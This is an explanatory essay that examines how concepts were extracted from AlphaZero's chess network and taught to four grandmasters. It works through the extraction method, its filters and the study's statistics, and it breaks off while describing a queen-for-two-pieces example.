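# Does human teachability show that a machine's concept is a good reason for a chess or Go move?

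## What is a good reason for a move?

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a Go program built by the London company DeepMind, played a five-game match against Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 world titles. On the 37th move of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth row from the edge. Playing there at that stage goes strongly against Go tradition, and professional commentators at first thought the move was a mistake, according to Envisioning's *move 37*. AlphaGo won the game and the match. Fan Hui, a professional who had lost to AlphaGo some months earlier, said in a statement published by Google Arts & Culture that the move "goes against all conventional teaching" and that no experienced human would have played it. Lee had thought of AlphaGo as a machine for calculating probabilities, but after seeing the move he thought, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative," according to Google DeepMind.

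Move 37 was evidently strong, but it is much less clear what made it strong, whether that had anything to do with why the program played it, and whether a person could learn it. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) treat the move as a prominent example of knowledge that machines have and people lack. They looked for more such knowledge in a later program, AlphaZero, and tried to teach it to four chess grandmasters. Whether such pupils can show, by learning a machine's concept, that it is a good reason for a move depends on what "reason" means and on how a program of this type chooses its moves.

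### How AlphaZero chooses a move

AlphaZero combines a search procedure and a neural network, which is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters. The network takes in a position and outputs a policy and a value. The policy gives a probability for each legal move. The value estimates how the game will end, as a number between −1 (a loss) and +1 (a win), with 0 for a draw.

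Before choosing a move, the program looks ahead using Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), rather than simply playing the move with the highest policy probability. The current position is the root of a tree. Each legal move is a branch to a new position, and each reply is a branch to another. The program explores this tree through many short simulations. Each simulation starts at the root and follows one move at a time until it reaches a position that the program has not yet evaluated. The network gives that position a value, and the program uses it to update the average value of every move along the path.

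At each step of the walk the program favours moves with a high average value, a high policy probability and few visits so far, as Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe. The usual form of the rule, known as PUCT, picks the move with the highest score on this formula:

Q + k · P · √N / (1 + n)

Q is the move's average value so far, from the point of view of the side to move. P is its policy probability, n is the number of simulations that have tried it, and N is the number that have passed through the position. The constant k sets how much weight exploration gets. As n grows, the second term shrinks, so the search eventually keeps visiting a move that the policy favoured only if its value is high enough. During training, AlphaZero runs 800 simulations for each move. In a match, it plays the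 move with the most visits at the root.

The policy thus limits the breadth of the tree and the value limits its depth, as the textbook-style overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also explains. The program spends few visits on unpromising moves and can judge a line without following it to checkmate. In the match that Silver and colleagues report, AlphaZero lost none of 100 chess games against Stockfish, then the champion among conventional engines, although it examined only about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million.

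Nobody gave AlphaZero any chess knowledge beyond the rules. Its parameters start out random, and it plays against itself: 44 million games for chess, in about nine hours. After the games, training adjusts the parameters to reduce the error

(z − v)² − π · log p

plus a small penalty on large parameters. Here z is the actual result and v the value that the network had predicted, while π stands for the search's distribution over moves and p for the network's policy. The network learns in this way to guess at a glance what the search found by labour, and a better network then makes for a better search. There is a condition attached. The search concentrates its visits on the moves with the highest estimated values, so it improves on the raw policy only as long as those estimates are accurate enough, a point that *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) makes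 explicitly.

AlphaGo, the older program, worked on similar lines, but its policy came first from thousands of expert human games. The number it gave for move 37, about one in ten thousand, was therefore an estimate of how likely a human was to play there. The move must have had a very high value to overcome so low a probability, as the blog post *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* observes. (In AlphaGo the value came partly from a network and partly from quick playouts to the end of the game.)

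Suppose, for example, that k in the formula is 1 and 10,000 simulations have passed through the position. A move with a policy probability of 0.5 and 5,000 visits gets an exploration bonus of about 0.01, and so does an untried move with a probability of 0.0001. The untried move then has a fair chance of being tried, and if the positions that follow it keep getting good evaluations, it will get more visits.

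### Sound, operative and taught reasons

In a much simpler case, White moves a rook from f1 to d1, and the d-file, the column of squares from d1 to d8, has no pawns. Chess players call such a file open, and beginners learn early to put their rooks on open files.

A **sound reason** for a move is a fact about the position that makes the move good, regardless of who notices it. Here the fact might be that no pawn blocks the rook, so it can go to d7 next move and attack Black's pawns from the side. Soundness depends on the position rather than the slogan, so if Black has a bishop that can capture the rook on d1 without being recaptured, the move is a blunder even though the file is just as open.

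With perfect play on both sides, every chess position is a win, a draw or a loss, so in principle a good move is one that preserves the best available result. For positions with at most six or seven pieces, an endgame tablebase, a precalculated database of perfect results and best moves, shows which moves are good. For all other positions, people rely on strong engines and the results of games, so a claim that a middlegame move is sound is nearly always an estimate.

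The **operative reason** for a move is whatever inside the player, human or machine, produced the choice. The same move can have different operative reasons. A human who moved her rook from f1 to d1 may have been thinking about the open file, or she may have seen that a bishop was attacking the rook. She may also have been repeating an opening line from memory with ten seconds left on her clock.

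In the 2016 version of Stockfish, one could look up the operative reason for a move, at least roughly. Its programmers had written a list of features, including the mobility of the pieces, the pawn structure and the safety of the king. The engine multiplied each feature by a weight, added up the results, and compared the totals at the ends of the lines it searched. AlphaZero has no such list. We can always truthfully say that d1 received the most visits because the policy and the values behind the move steered the search toward it.

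Schut and colleagues call something close to this the "mathematical reason" why AlphaZero chooses one rollout, their word for a line of play in the search tree, over another. They add that many conceptual explanations may fit the same choice. For example, "because the d-file is open" gives the operative reason only if something in the network responds to open files and affected the move.

The **taught reason** is what a learner takes away from examples or explanations of the machine's moves. Suppose a student studies ten positions in which AlphaZero plays a rook to an open d-file. She may conclude that rooks belong on open files, or that they belong on the d-file. If Black's queen stood on d8 in most of the examples, she may have learned to put a rook opposite the enemy queen, possibly without being able to put it into words. The ten positions support all three lessons equally well, and only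 new positions, such as one with the c-file open and the queen elsewhere, would distinguish them.

Sometimes the three coincide. A coach plays the rook to d1 because the file is open, the open file does make the move good, and the student learns exactly that. But they can also differ, as with the player who was only getting away from the bishop. There was a sound reason for her move, but she didn't act on it. If she now explains the move to a student by pointing to the open file, the student learns a sound reason that played no part in her decision.

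### Artifacts and rationalizations

In their work on AlphaZero, Schut and colleagues define a "concept" as a unit of knowledge. They represent it as a direction in the network's internal activations, which are the numbers the network computes as it turns a position into its two outputs. There are two quite different ways to distrust such a concept.

The concept may be an **artifact**, a pattern produced by the tree search or the extraction method that reflects nothing general about good play. The search must pick a move even when two are equally good, and a concept extracted from such picks would explain only an arbitrary choice. Schut and colleagues therefore discard pairs of lines whose estimated values and visit counts are close.

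Errors in the network are another possible source. Silver and colleagues concede that a deep network may introduce spurious errors into its evaluations. They argue that MCTS tends to cancel these errors because it averages over a whole subtree, whereas the search in a conventional engine passes the largest errors up to the root. But averaging cancels errors only when some evaluations are too high and others too low. If the network overrates an entire family of similar positions, their average will also be too high, and the search will consistently steer towards them, which could look very much like a principle to an observer.

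A concept may also be a **rationalization**, a reason offered for a choice that it did not produce. The player who fled from the bishop and afterwards tells the spectators that she wanted the open file is rationalizing, though her explanation may be good chess and she may believe it. In *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1990) recalls umpiring at first base in a baseball game and jerking up his thumb to signal that the runner was out while yelling "SAFE!" When asked which he had meant, he could not tell. He decided that his voice should count because he was more practised at speaking than at signalling, a judgment he says anyone else could have made. If a person can fail to know his own reasons like this, an onlooker's fluent explanation of a machine's move deserves at least as much caution. Dennett also concedes to the biologists Stephen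 Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin, critics of the habit of finding a purpose for every trait, that one can always invent a plausible story and that its plausibility does not prove it true.

A concept is an artifact if it is not a sound reason for the move, and a rationalization if it is not the actual reason the player chose it. A systematic error in the network's values could be an artifact and still be what made the program choose the move, while the best explanation in a grandmaster's book could be sound and still be a rationalization. Evidence that a concept is not one of these may therefore not show that it isn't the other.

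### Reasons that nobody represents

A reason can exist without being in anybody's head or in any part of a machine. Dennett gave a well-known example in "A Cure for the Common Code?", reprinted in his collection *Brainstorms* (1978). The designer of a chess program had complained to him that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an early queen is a target, and an opponent of that program could usually count on chasing it around the board. Yet although the program represented many things, none of them meant "I should get my queen out early".

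How can a program have such a habit if nothing in it states the habit? Robert Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, quotes the passage and works through several possibilities:

- While it runs, the program may set itself the goal of bringing out its highest-rated piece whenever a certain condition holds. If the condition usually holds early in the game, the goal "deploy the queen" does exist in the machine for a while, although no programmer wrote it. Cummins finds this case boring and sets it aside.
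- The program may consider its lower-rated pieces first and turn to the queen only when it finds no acceptable move for them. If its scoring rewards aggression, few opening moves score well, and it turns to the queen much too soon.
- The program may have a set of mediocre tactics for seizing the centre. Good opponents frustrate them until a queen move is the only way left to protect the knights. Nothing in the program has to do with the queen at all, and Cummins comments that the early queen is really the opponent's goal.
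- The program may contain the plain instruction to deploy the queen early. Cummins denies that even this amounts to a belief, since the program carries out the instruction without representing it, much as a rubber band stretches when someone pulls it.

The designer's remark predicts the play equally well in all of these cases. It is a fair account of what produces the moves in some of them, but Cummins himself judges it misleading where the opponents draw the queen out. An opponent who has learned to expect the early queen has learned something true and useful, but he can't tell from his successful predictions which of these programs he is playing against.

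The queen's outings were a bad habit, but good moves can also have reasons that nothing represents. Dennett calls such reasons "free-floating rationales". His standard examples are biological. A biologist who asks why certain birds lay four eggs supposes that four is somehow better than three or five, and works out what the food supply and the chances of survival would have to be for that to be so. If the answer stands up to testing, it is the reason for the four eggs, even though no bird ever thought of it and natural selection cannot think.

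Dennett (2009), in *Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning"*, traces the idea to a Victorian critic of Darwin, who complained that on Darwin's theory one could make a perfect machine without knowing how to make it. Dennett thinks the critic understood Darwin correctly. He finds the same inversion in Alan Turing's work on computation, where a machine can calculate perfectly without knowing what arithmetic is. AlphaZero's training resembles natural selection in this respect. It strengthens whatever parameter settings lead to better results, so a habit of putting rooks on open files can survive because it wins games, whether or not anything in the network represents an open file.

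The blog post *In Search of Dennett's Free-Floating Rationales* (2015) objects that the idea turns a pattern into a thing, and one may wonder what a floating reason adds to the fact that four eggs do better than five. The post quotes Dennett's reply that such rationales are no more ghostly than numbers or centres of gravity. The dispute is hard to settle in biology, partly because so much depends on how the biologist describes the problem the animal faces. Chess leaves less room for dispute because the rules determine which moves win. One can check, and possibly refute, a statement such as "this move wins because Black's king cannot reach the pawn", whatever one's view of the metaphysics.

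An endgame tablebase shows that a reason for a move can be sound even if the source of the move doesn't contain it. Programmers build the table by working backwards through all the possible positions, and it contains results and best moves but no explanations. Suppose that White has a king, a rook and a pawn on the b-file, that Black has a king and a rook, and that the table lists a single winning move, rook to d1. A chess teacher can explain that the move stops Black's king, which is on the right-hand side of the board, from crossing the d-file to stop the pawn, because a king may not step onto a square that a rook attacks. That reason is sound, although the table doesn't contain it and a player who merely copies the move doesn't have it. A student who studied enough of the table's moves might work the reason out, and would then have learned it from a source that lacks it.

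Schut and colleagues want AI systems to extend human knowledge by teaching people "the fundamental principles behind their decisions". A sound principle can extend human knowledge even if it played no part in the machine's decisions. A concept is teachable if a learner who studies examples of it does better on new ones, so teachability raises two questions. When grandmasters improve in this way, does that show that they have learned a sound reason for the moves? And does it show that AlphaZero chose the moves for the same reason?

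## How were concepts extracted from AlphaZero?

Earlier studies of AlphaZero's network started from concepts that people already had and looked for traces of them in its activations. Schut and colleagues wanted concepts that people might lack, so they started from the program's tree search rather than a list of named concepts or labelled positions. After a search, the tree records which line AlphaZero settled on and which lines it rated lower. Each pairing of the chosen line with a lower-rated one gives a little evidence of what the program favours. The method turns these pairs into inequalities, solves for a vector that satisfies them, and discards most of the vectors it finds.

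Schut, Tomašev and colleagues first described the method in a 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*. Some of the settings in its appendix considerably affect what we can conclude from a vector.

### From positions to pairs of lines

Schut and colleagues first selected positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of AlphaZero ranked different moves first. The versions differed in strength by 75 points on the Elo scale, the rating scale of competitive chess, which means the stronger one can expect to score about 61% against the weaker. The weaker version was a checkpoint, a copy of the network saved partway through training, in this case after 512,000 training iterations. Positions where the versions disagree should reflect what the network learned late in training, which is more likely to be complex. But the versions can also disagree because two moves are about equally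 good, and then there is nothing to learn from the position.

For each position, Schut and colleagues ran the tree search and read off the chosen rollout, the line in which both sides keep making the move with the best estimated value. They contrasted it with "subpar" rollouts from the same tree. In one of their examples, White's queen and rooks are ready to attack a weakened black king on f8, and most players would continue by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead plays its queen to c1 to regroup the pieces on the other side of the board, which according to Schut and colleagues is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. The chosen rollout starts with the queen move, and a line that starts with the capture could serve as a subpar one.

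In their preprint, Schut and colleagues exclude such toss-ups by requiring a subpar line to trail the chosen one by at least 0.20 in value, 10% in visits, or both. Value runs from −1 to +1, so a gap of 0.20 corresponds to about ten extra points in a hundred games, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw.

Some subpar lines branch off at the root, and others follow the chosen line for one or more moves first. Each line is 5 or 10 positions long, and a subpar line has at least five positions after it leaves the chosen one. The later branches add comparisons, so fewer vectors fit them all. This should reduce noise and make one vector less likely to mix several unrelated ideas.

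A concept can explain a plan by what the plan increases, such as the activity of the pieces, or by what it avoids increasing, such as the loss of pieces. Schut and colleagues call the second kind prophylactic and reverse the inequalities for it. Mathematically, the two kinds differ only in sign, because multiplying a vector that is lower along the whole chosen line by −1 gives one that is higher along it. For example, a vector for losing pieces becomes a vector for keeping them.

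### The optimisation problem

The network computes its activations layer by layer. Schut and colleagues worked with layer 19, the last layer of the network's main body, and layer 23, in the part that computes the policy. Each layer has 16,384 activations.

Schut and colleagues picked these layers by comparing AlphaZero's games with grandmasters' games. They used 17,184 positions, which is more than the number of dimensions in any layer, and computed how many linearly independent directions the activations spanned. In layer 19, the activations spanned 8,269 directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games. In layer 23, they spanned 6,771 and 6,544. AlphaZero's games had no such surplus in the positions themselves, before they entered the network (728 directions, against 730 for the human games). Schut and colleagues take the surplus in the activations as a hint that AlphaZero's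 games contain concepts that human games do not. The measure is rough, because it counts a direction in full even if the activations hardly vary along it, and a direction may have nothing to do with playing well.

A concept vector v has one weight for each activation in the layer. The inner product v · z, which is the sum of each activation multiplied by its weight, measures how strongly the concept is present in a position. This method assumes that the network encodes concepts linearly, as directions. Much work on other networks supports this assumption, but Schut and colleagues accept that they may miss concepts encoded in other ways.

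The problem they then solve is

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t, j) for all t ≤ T and j ≤ J

Here z⁺(t) is the activations t moves into the chosen line, and z⁻(t, j) is the activations at the same depth in the subpar line that starts at depth j. T is the length of the lines, and J, usually T − 5, is the greatest depth at which a subpar line may start. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Making this sum small tends to set most weights to exactly zero, so the concept depends on few activations. This is how Schut and colleagues express their requirement that a concept be a *unit* of knowledge with nothing superfluous in it. The problem is also convex, so a solver cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best.

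As written, however, the problem can be solved by setting every weight to zero, which is useless. Both sides of every inequality are then zero, so all the conditions hold, and no vector has a smaller sum. Schut and colleagues presumably added something to rule this out, since the vectors they used were not zero, but they don't state it in the article. Their implementation notes in the preprint's appendix name the solver, CVXPY, but give no margin or normalisation of the vector.

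The usual remedy is to require that the chosen line win each comparison by a fixed margin:

v · (z⁺ − z⁻) ≥ 1

The margin of 1 is arbitrary, because a margin of 5 would multiply the solution by five without changing its direction. The method also has to skip any steps that the two lines share before they diverge, because the difference there is zero and no weights can make it 1.

A small case shows what the solver does. Suppose that the layer has three activations instead of 16,384, and that we compare two lines at two steps. At the first step the activations are (2, 1, 3) in the chosen line and (1, 1, 1) in the subpar line, so the difference is (1, 0, 2). At the second step the difference is (1, 1, −1). With a margin of 1, we need weights (a, b, c) such that

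a + 2c ≥ 1

a + b − c ≥ 1

and |a| + |b| + |c| is as small as possible. The answer is (1, 0, 0). It meets both conditions exactly, and the sum is 1. To see that nothing smaller works, take the average of the two conditions, a + b/2 + c/2 ≥ 1. Weight on b or c counts only half as much as weight on a, so the cheapest solution puts everything on a. The "concept" here is just the first activation, which is higher by 1 in the chosen line at both steps.

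### Why finding a vector proves little

The vector (0, 1.5, 0.5) also passes both comparisons by exactly 1. The solver rejects it because its sum is 2, but it fits the evidence just as well as an account of why the chosen line was better. The winning vector depends only on the first activation, which this vector ignores. Now take a new pair of lines in which the difference is (−1, 2, 0). The winning vector gives −1 and ranks the subpar line higher, while the other gives 3 and ranks the chosen line higher. We could not have worked out which vector to believe from the two original comparisons, much as a student could not tell from ten rook moves to the d-file whether the lesson was about open files.

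With more dimensions this gets worse. Let D be a matrix whose n rows are the differences between chosen and subpar activations, each with d components. If the rows are linearly independent, which is possible only if n is at most d, then the equation

D v = b

has a solution for *every* list b of n numbers. Let b consist of ones, and the solution v favours the chosen line by exactly 1 in every comparison. So a suitable vector exists whatever the positions happen to be about.

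Some entries of b can also be minus one. Suppose a coin were tossed for each comparison, and the labels "chosen" and "subpar" were swapped whenever it landed tails. Some vector would still satisfy all the inequalities, and the solver would return it as a concept. This is the mathematical basis for the worry that an extracted concept is an artifact.

In the actual method, with lines of 10 positions and one subpar line from each depth from 0 to 5, the formula gives 45 comparisons in which the two positions differ. With lines of 5 positions, it gives five. The method has 16,384 weights with which to satisfy these comparisons. The activations don't use all of those dimensions (the figure for layer 19 is 8,269), but the comparisons from well over a hundred starting positions would have to be pooled before they could no longer all be independent.

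The sparsity of a concept vector isn't evidence that the method found a real concept. If a problem of this type has any solution, it has a best solution with no more non-zero weights than there are comparisons. Forty-five comparisons with random labels would therefore still give a vector with at least 16,339 zeros.

Schut and colleagues expect "some or many" of their vectors to represent known concepts or to apply to only one position. They also tested the method on concepts that people had already labelled, where many positions each supply an inequality, and report that it found good vectors from little data. This is evidence that the optimisation can recover an existing concept, but it does not show whether a few dozen comparisons from a search tree reflect a concept at all.

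Finding a vector that fits the activations does not show that the network uses it. Schut's doctoral thesis, *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge* (2025), separates locating a concept in a model from verifying that it influences the model's behaviour. Establishing influence requires changing the activations along the vector and checking whether the move changes, which a separate concept-amplification experiment does.

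The filters have to carry the weight, then. The first of them tests each vector on positions other than the ones that produced it.

### Teaching the concept to an earlier AlphaZero

For each candidate vector, Schut and colleagues search a collection of positions for prototypes, which are positions where the vector scores the chosen line at least as high as a subpar line at every step. Qualifying is not very hard. An arbitrary vector has an even chance of getting one comparison right, so if five comparisons were independent, it would get all five right in one position out of 32. That would be about 124 positions in a set of 3,974, a size that Schut and colleagues mention in the preprint's appendix. The true number would probably be higher, because successive positions in a line resemble each other and a vector that gets one comparison right will tend to get the next one right too.

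So a useless vector can have plenty of prototypes, but studying some of them should not help with the others, because they should have nothing relevant in common. Schut and colleagues test whether studying some prototypes helps with others by using a student network, in a procedure similar to the one they later used with the grandmasters.

The student has to understand chess but not the concept. They go back through the checkpoints from AlphaZero's training and take the latest one whose policy agrees with the final AlphaZero's policy on less than 20% of the concept's positions. Agreement here means only that both policies give the highest probability to the same move. Then they divide the prototypes at random into a training set and a test set, and train the student to imitate the teacher on the training set by reducing

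Σ π log(π / p)

where π is the teacher's probability for a move, p is the student's, and the sum runs over the legal moves. (This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.) If the teacher gives two moves 0.9 and 0.1 while the student gives both 0.5, the sum is about 0.37, and it falls to zero as the student comes round to 0.9 and 0.1. The student thus learns how the teacher rates every legal move, a much richer lesson than a human pupil gets from seeing the best line.

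After training, the researchers count how often student and teacher agree on the first move in the test set. A student might improve by copying a much stronger player, whatever positions it studied, so they also train the student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. They use AlphaZero's games rather than human ones so that the quality of play is no worse and the positions are of a type the network knows. In the published examples, which start from a checkpoint saved after 16,000 training iterations, the student did much better on the concept's test positions after studying prototypes than after studying random positions.

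After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, the student agreed with the teacher on the concept's positions about as often as checkpoints that had trained by self-play for 10,000 to 250,000 iterations. Schut and colleagues say that in a baseline where a random vector picks the prototypes, the student doesn't improve. This control is important because the argument from dimensions gives reason to worry about random vectors.

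The student that studied prototypes also did better on *random* positions than the student that had practised on random positions, so part of the benefit must extend beyond the concept. Perhaps prototypes are good teaching material because a position qualifies only if the search found one line clearly better than another. To separate the effect of a concept from that of good teaching material, one could teach the student one concept and test it on another. None of the four combinations that Schut and colleagues plot does this, because they always pair a concept with random positions.

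The test still rules out memorisation, because the student was not trained on the test positions. Training on the prototypes would not help the student predict AlphaZero's moves in new positions if the concept vector fitted only the position it came from, or if AlphaZero's choices on the prototypes were arbitrary. So for the concepts that pass, the prototypes very probably share some regularity in the moves AlphaZero chooses.

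But a regularity in the teacher's play can be a mistake. The test scores the student on how often it agrees with the teacher, without checking whether the teacher's moves win. If AlphaZero consistently overrates a certain type of attack, the student will learn to recommend it too, more easily than it would learn a subtle but correct idea, and the concept will pass. The test also uses the moves favoured by the teacher's policy rather than the results of its tree search, although the search supplied the comparisons used to find the concept vector. The student can therefore pass by learning which moves the network favours before any search, even in positions where the search would choose differently.

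The student is also an odd choice for testing a concept, because it is an earlier version of the teacher. The two networks have the same architecture, so patterns that are easy for one to compute are easy for the other. They also share all their training up to the checkpoint that Schut and colleagues saved as the student, and the teacher's parameters developed from that checkpoint. The activations that the teacher relies on may already exist in the student in a weak form, and 50 passes may be enough to strengthen them. We therefore learn little from the student's success about whether the concept is a good one.

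A student network with a different design, trained on other games, would be more independent. Grading the student's answers independently matters at least as much, and would require an endgame tablebase or games in which the student plays on from the test positions with and without the lesson. Schut and colleagues caution in the preprint that teaching an AI agent may differ from teaching people. A network may well learn from patterns no human would notice, spread thinly across thousands of activations.

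A smaller problem is that, according to the printed formulas, Schut and colleagues measure the student's progress on the same positions they use to pick a student that rarely agrees with the teacher. A checkpoint that scores low partly by chance will tend to score higher after any training. The comparison with training on random positions corrects for this, since both training runs start from the same student. But when the same positions are also used to choose which concepts to keep, the scores of the chosen concepts will be somewhat inflated, because the selection favors concepts that scored well partly by chance.

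Schut and colleagues report that 97.6% of the concepts dropped out at this stage. They link the figure to the rule for choosing the student, whose agreement with AlphaZero on a concept's positions must be below 20%. A teachable concept can fail this rule because the available checkpoints already agree with AlphaZero too often. The article does not separate concepts without a suitable student from concepts that a student tried and failed to learn, so the 97.6% measures neither the rate of unteachable concepts nor the rate of artifacts.

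### Comparing AlphaZero's games with human games

A teachable concept may already be familiar to humans. The student would presumably do well with a vector for "put rooks on open files", but grandmasters already know that idea. Choosing positions on which the two versions disagreed already favours concepts AlphaZero learned late, but humans may have learned some of these early. Schut and colleagues therefore added a filter for novelty.

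It compares how well two sets of building blocks can reproduce a concept vector. They pass positions from AlphaZero's games through the network and compute a set of perpendicular basis vectors for the resulting activations, using a standard technique called singular value decomposition. They do the same for positions from human games. Then they take k vectors from each set, find the combination of each that comes closest to v, and subtract one error from the other:

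novelty = ‖v − best human combination‖² − ‖v − best AlphaZero combination‖²

The score is positive if AlphaZero's games supply the better building blocks.

For example, suppose that k = 1, v = (0.6, 0.8), the human games supply the vector (1, 0), and AlphaZero's games supply (0, 1). The closest multiple of the human vector to v is (0.6, 0), with a squared error of 0.64. The closest multiple of AlphaZero's vector is (0, 0.8), with a squared error of 0.36. The score is the difference between these errors, 0.28, so the concept passes.

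Schut and colleagues use the same k for both sets, because AlphaZero's games span more directions and would otherwise have an unfair advantage. They repeat the calculation for various values of k and accept a concept only if its score is positive for all of them. This filter removed 27.1% of the concepts that had survived the teachability stage. If 1,000 vectors had entered the teachability filter, 24 would have passed it, and 17 or 18 of those would have passed the second filter.

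"Novel" has a narrow meaning here. The filter uses AlphaZero's network to represent human games, so it can detect only what that network represents about them. Novelty is also a matter of degree, and a slightly positive score is enough. Schut and colleagues note that a new concept may be closely related to familiar ones, such as sacrificing material, and may be new only in the arrangements of pieces to which it applies. They chose a numerical measure partly because the method doesn't describe concepts in words that an expert could compare with the chess literature.

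The novelty filter does not protect against artifacts of self-play. A pattern may be common in AlphaZero's games and rare in grandmasters' games because grandmasters overlooked something good, or because they had good reason to avoid it. A peculiar habit that AlphaZero developed in self-play would therefore get a high novelty score for the same reason as a real discovery. If any such habits got past the student network, which had learned from the same self-play, the novelty filter would tend to keep them and discard more orthodox concepts. The concepts shown to the grandmasters had passed both filters, but neither filter included a judgment, independent of AlphaZero, of whether the moves were good.

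## What did four grandmasters learn from AlphaZero's concepts?

Until then, only neural networks had studied the concepts that passed both filters. Schut and colleagues tried 13 of these concepts on four grandmasters, all current or former holders of a world title and all in the top 0.004% of internationally ranked players. The blog post *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, on the chess site Lichess, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Schut and colleagues do not publish which grandmaster gave which answer.

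The researchers wanted to teach grandmasters because they suspected that only players at the frontier of human chess knowledge could learn concepts just beyond it. They borrowed this idea from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who described a zone of tasks that a learner can do with help but not yet alone.

### Three phases

Chess trainers often teach a theme through puzzles. To teach sacrifices, a trainer gives students positions in which a sacrifice works, and the students develop a sense of when to look for one. Schut and colleagues used their prototypes in the same way, as puzzles whose correct answer was the move AlphaZero had chosen.

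In Phase 1, each grandmaster tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, which gave a baseline. In Phase 2, the grandmaster saw the same puzzles again with the continuations that AlphaZero's search had found. According to *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, these were a main line and a few relevant variations. In Phase 3, the grandmaster tried to solve four new puzzles for each of the same concepts. In every phase, the players also wrote down their thoughts.

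The players saw no labels or descriptions of the concepts, and nobody told them which puzzles belonged together. To learn a concept, they had to work out from the moves what several positions had in common. Schut and colleagues chose this form of teaching partly because it avoids the errors that can arise when a person or program puts a machine's idea into words. But it also means we know which moves the players chose, not what they thought the lesson was.

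The researchers randomly split each concept's puzzles between Phase 1 and Phase 3 so that they couldn't, even unintentionally, save the easier ones for the end. A random split removes that bias on average, but with only four puzzles per concept in each phase, one set can easily be harder than the other.

Each grandmaster also got different concepts, so only one player was taught each concept. The puzzles took a lot of time and the players had little. Schut and colleagues couldn't tell in advance which concepts people would be able to learn, so they preferred to try many. If a score did not rise, the concept may have been too hard, or the player may have been tired.

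### The scores

All four players agreed with AlphaZero more often after the lesson:

| Grandmaster | Phase 1 | Phase 3 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | +42 |
| Second | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | +25 |
| Third | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | +17 |
| Fourth | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) | +22 |

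The percentages and the last row are calculated from the published counts. Schut and colleagues report a gain of 6% for the fourth grandmaster, which is one extra solved puzzle divided by 16, but this player had only 15 puzzles in Phase 3. They do not explain the missing puzzle. They also write that each grandmaster saw 36 to 48 puzzles. This evidently counts the Phase 1 puzzles twice, since three players faced 24 different positions and the fourth faced 31.

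Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give this average a standard error of 0.12, call the gain statistically significant, and conclude that people could learn most of the concepts.

A correct answer here means only that the player chose AlphaZero's move, which does not by itself make the move good.

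### How strong is the evidence?

Schut and colleagues report the standard error of 0.12. The other statistics below follow from the published counts by simple arithmetic.

The evidence that the lesson helped looks strongest when all the puzzles are pooled. If the lesson had no effect and every puzzle were an independent trial, a difference as large as that between 13/52 and 24/51 would occur about 2% of the time (p ≈ 0.02). The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about 4 to 40 percentage points, so even if the trials were independent, the effect could be anywhere from small to very large.

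But the puzzles are not independent. A player's answers all depend on that player's strength and form on the day, and puzzles for one concept should resemble each other, since the method grouped them by similarity. Treating each player as a single observation allows for this. All four improved, and if gains and losses were equally likely, four results in the same direction would happen one time in eight. A t-test, which also uses the size of the gains, gives a p-value of about 0.045, but with four observations this depends heavily on the assumption that gains follow a bell curve.

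The first grandmaster has a large influence on the total. Without this player, the scores go from 13/40 to 19/39, and the p-value rises to about 0.14. Leaving out the best result after seeing the data is not a fair test. But this player started at 0 out of 12 and could not have scored lower, and at least part of the gain is probably a recovery from an unlucky start.

Counting by concept gives even weaker evidence. Leaving out the three concepts with no change, scores rose on 8 and fell on 2. Ten tosses of a fair coin give a split at least this uneven about 11% of the time. This sign test ignores the size of each change, so it can miss a real effect, but the result gives little support for one.

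The reported standard error of 0.12 is hard to reconcile with these numbers. The standard error of an average is normally the standard deviation of the individual values, s, divided by the square root of how many there are. Here the values are the changes in the 13 concepts. They add up to 11, the difference between 24 and 13, and 11/13 is indeed 0.85. Every change is a whole number of puzzles. With 8 gains, 3 zeros and 2 losses, the least spread-out set of changes that adds up to 11 has five gains of 2, three gains of 1, three zeros and two losses of 1. The squares of these changes add up to 25, so

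s² = (25 − 11²/13) / 12 ≈ 1.31

s / √13 ≈ 0.32

Any other set of changes that fits the published breakdown has a larger standard error. For the standard error to be near 0.12, almost every concept would have to gain the same amount. For example, it would be 0.10 if 11 concepts had gained exactly one puzzle and the other two had not changed, but then no concept could have declined. Schut and colleagues do not say in the article how they calculated 0.12, so it may not be an ordinary standard error. If it is, it is too small by a factor of at least two and a half. With the corrected standard error, the average gain would be at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, rather than 7, and the p-value would be at least 0.02.

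So the overall improvement is probably not just luck, but the evidence is a good deal thinner than the printed standard error suggests.

The claim about the majority of concepts is weaker. Suppose a player has a one in three chance of solving any puzzle, which is close to the overall success rate, and the lesson teaches nothing. With four puzzles before and four after, the score will still rise about 35% of the time, fall about 35% of the time and stay the same otherwise. If none of the 13 concepts taught the players anything, we should therefore expect scores to rise for four or five of them. Scores rose for eight, but we can't tell from the scores which of those concepts a player learned and which improved because the second set of puzzles happened to suit the player better.

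### A queen for two pieces

Schut and colleagues describe one of the successful concepts in detail. The grandmaster who studied it solved none of the four puzzles in Phase 1 and two of the four in Phase 3. In one of the missed Phase 1 puzzles, White must choose its ninth move. The grandmaster moved the bishop to e3, a natural move that develops a piece and helps control the centre. AlphaZero moved it to g5.

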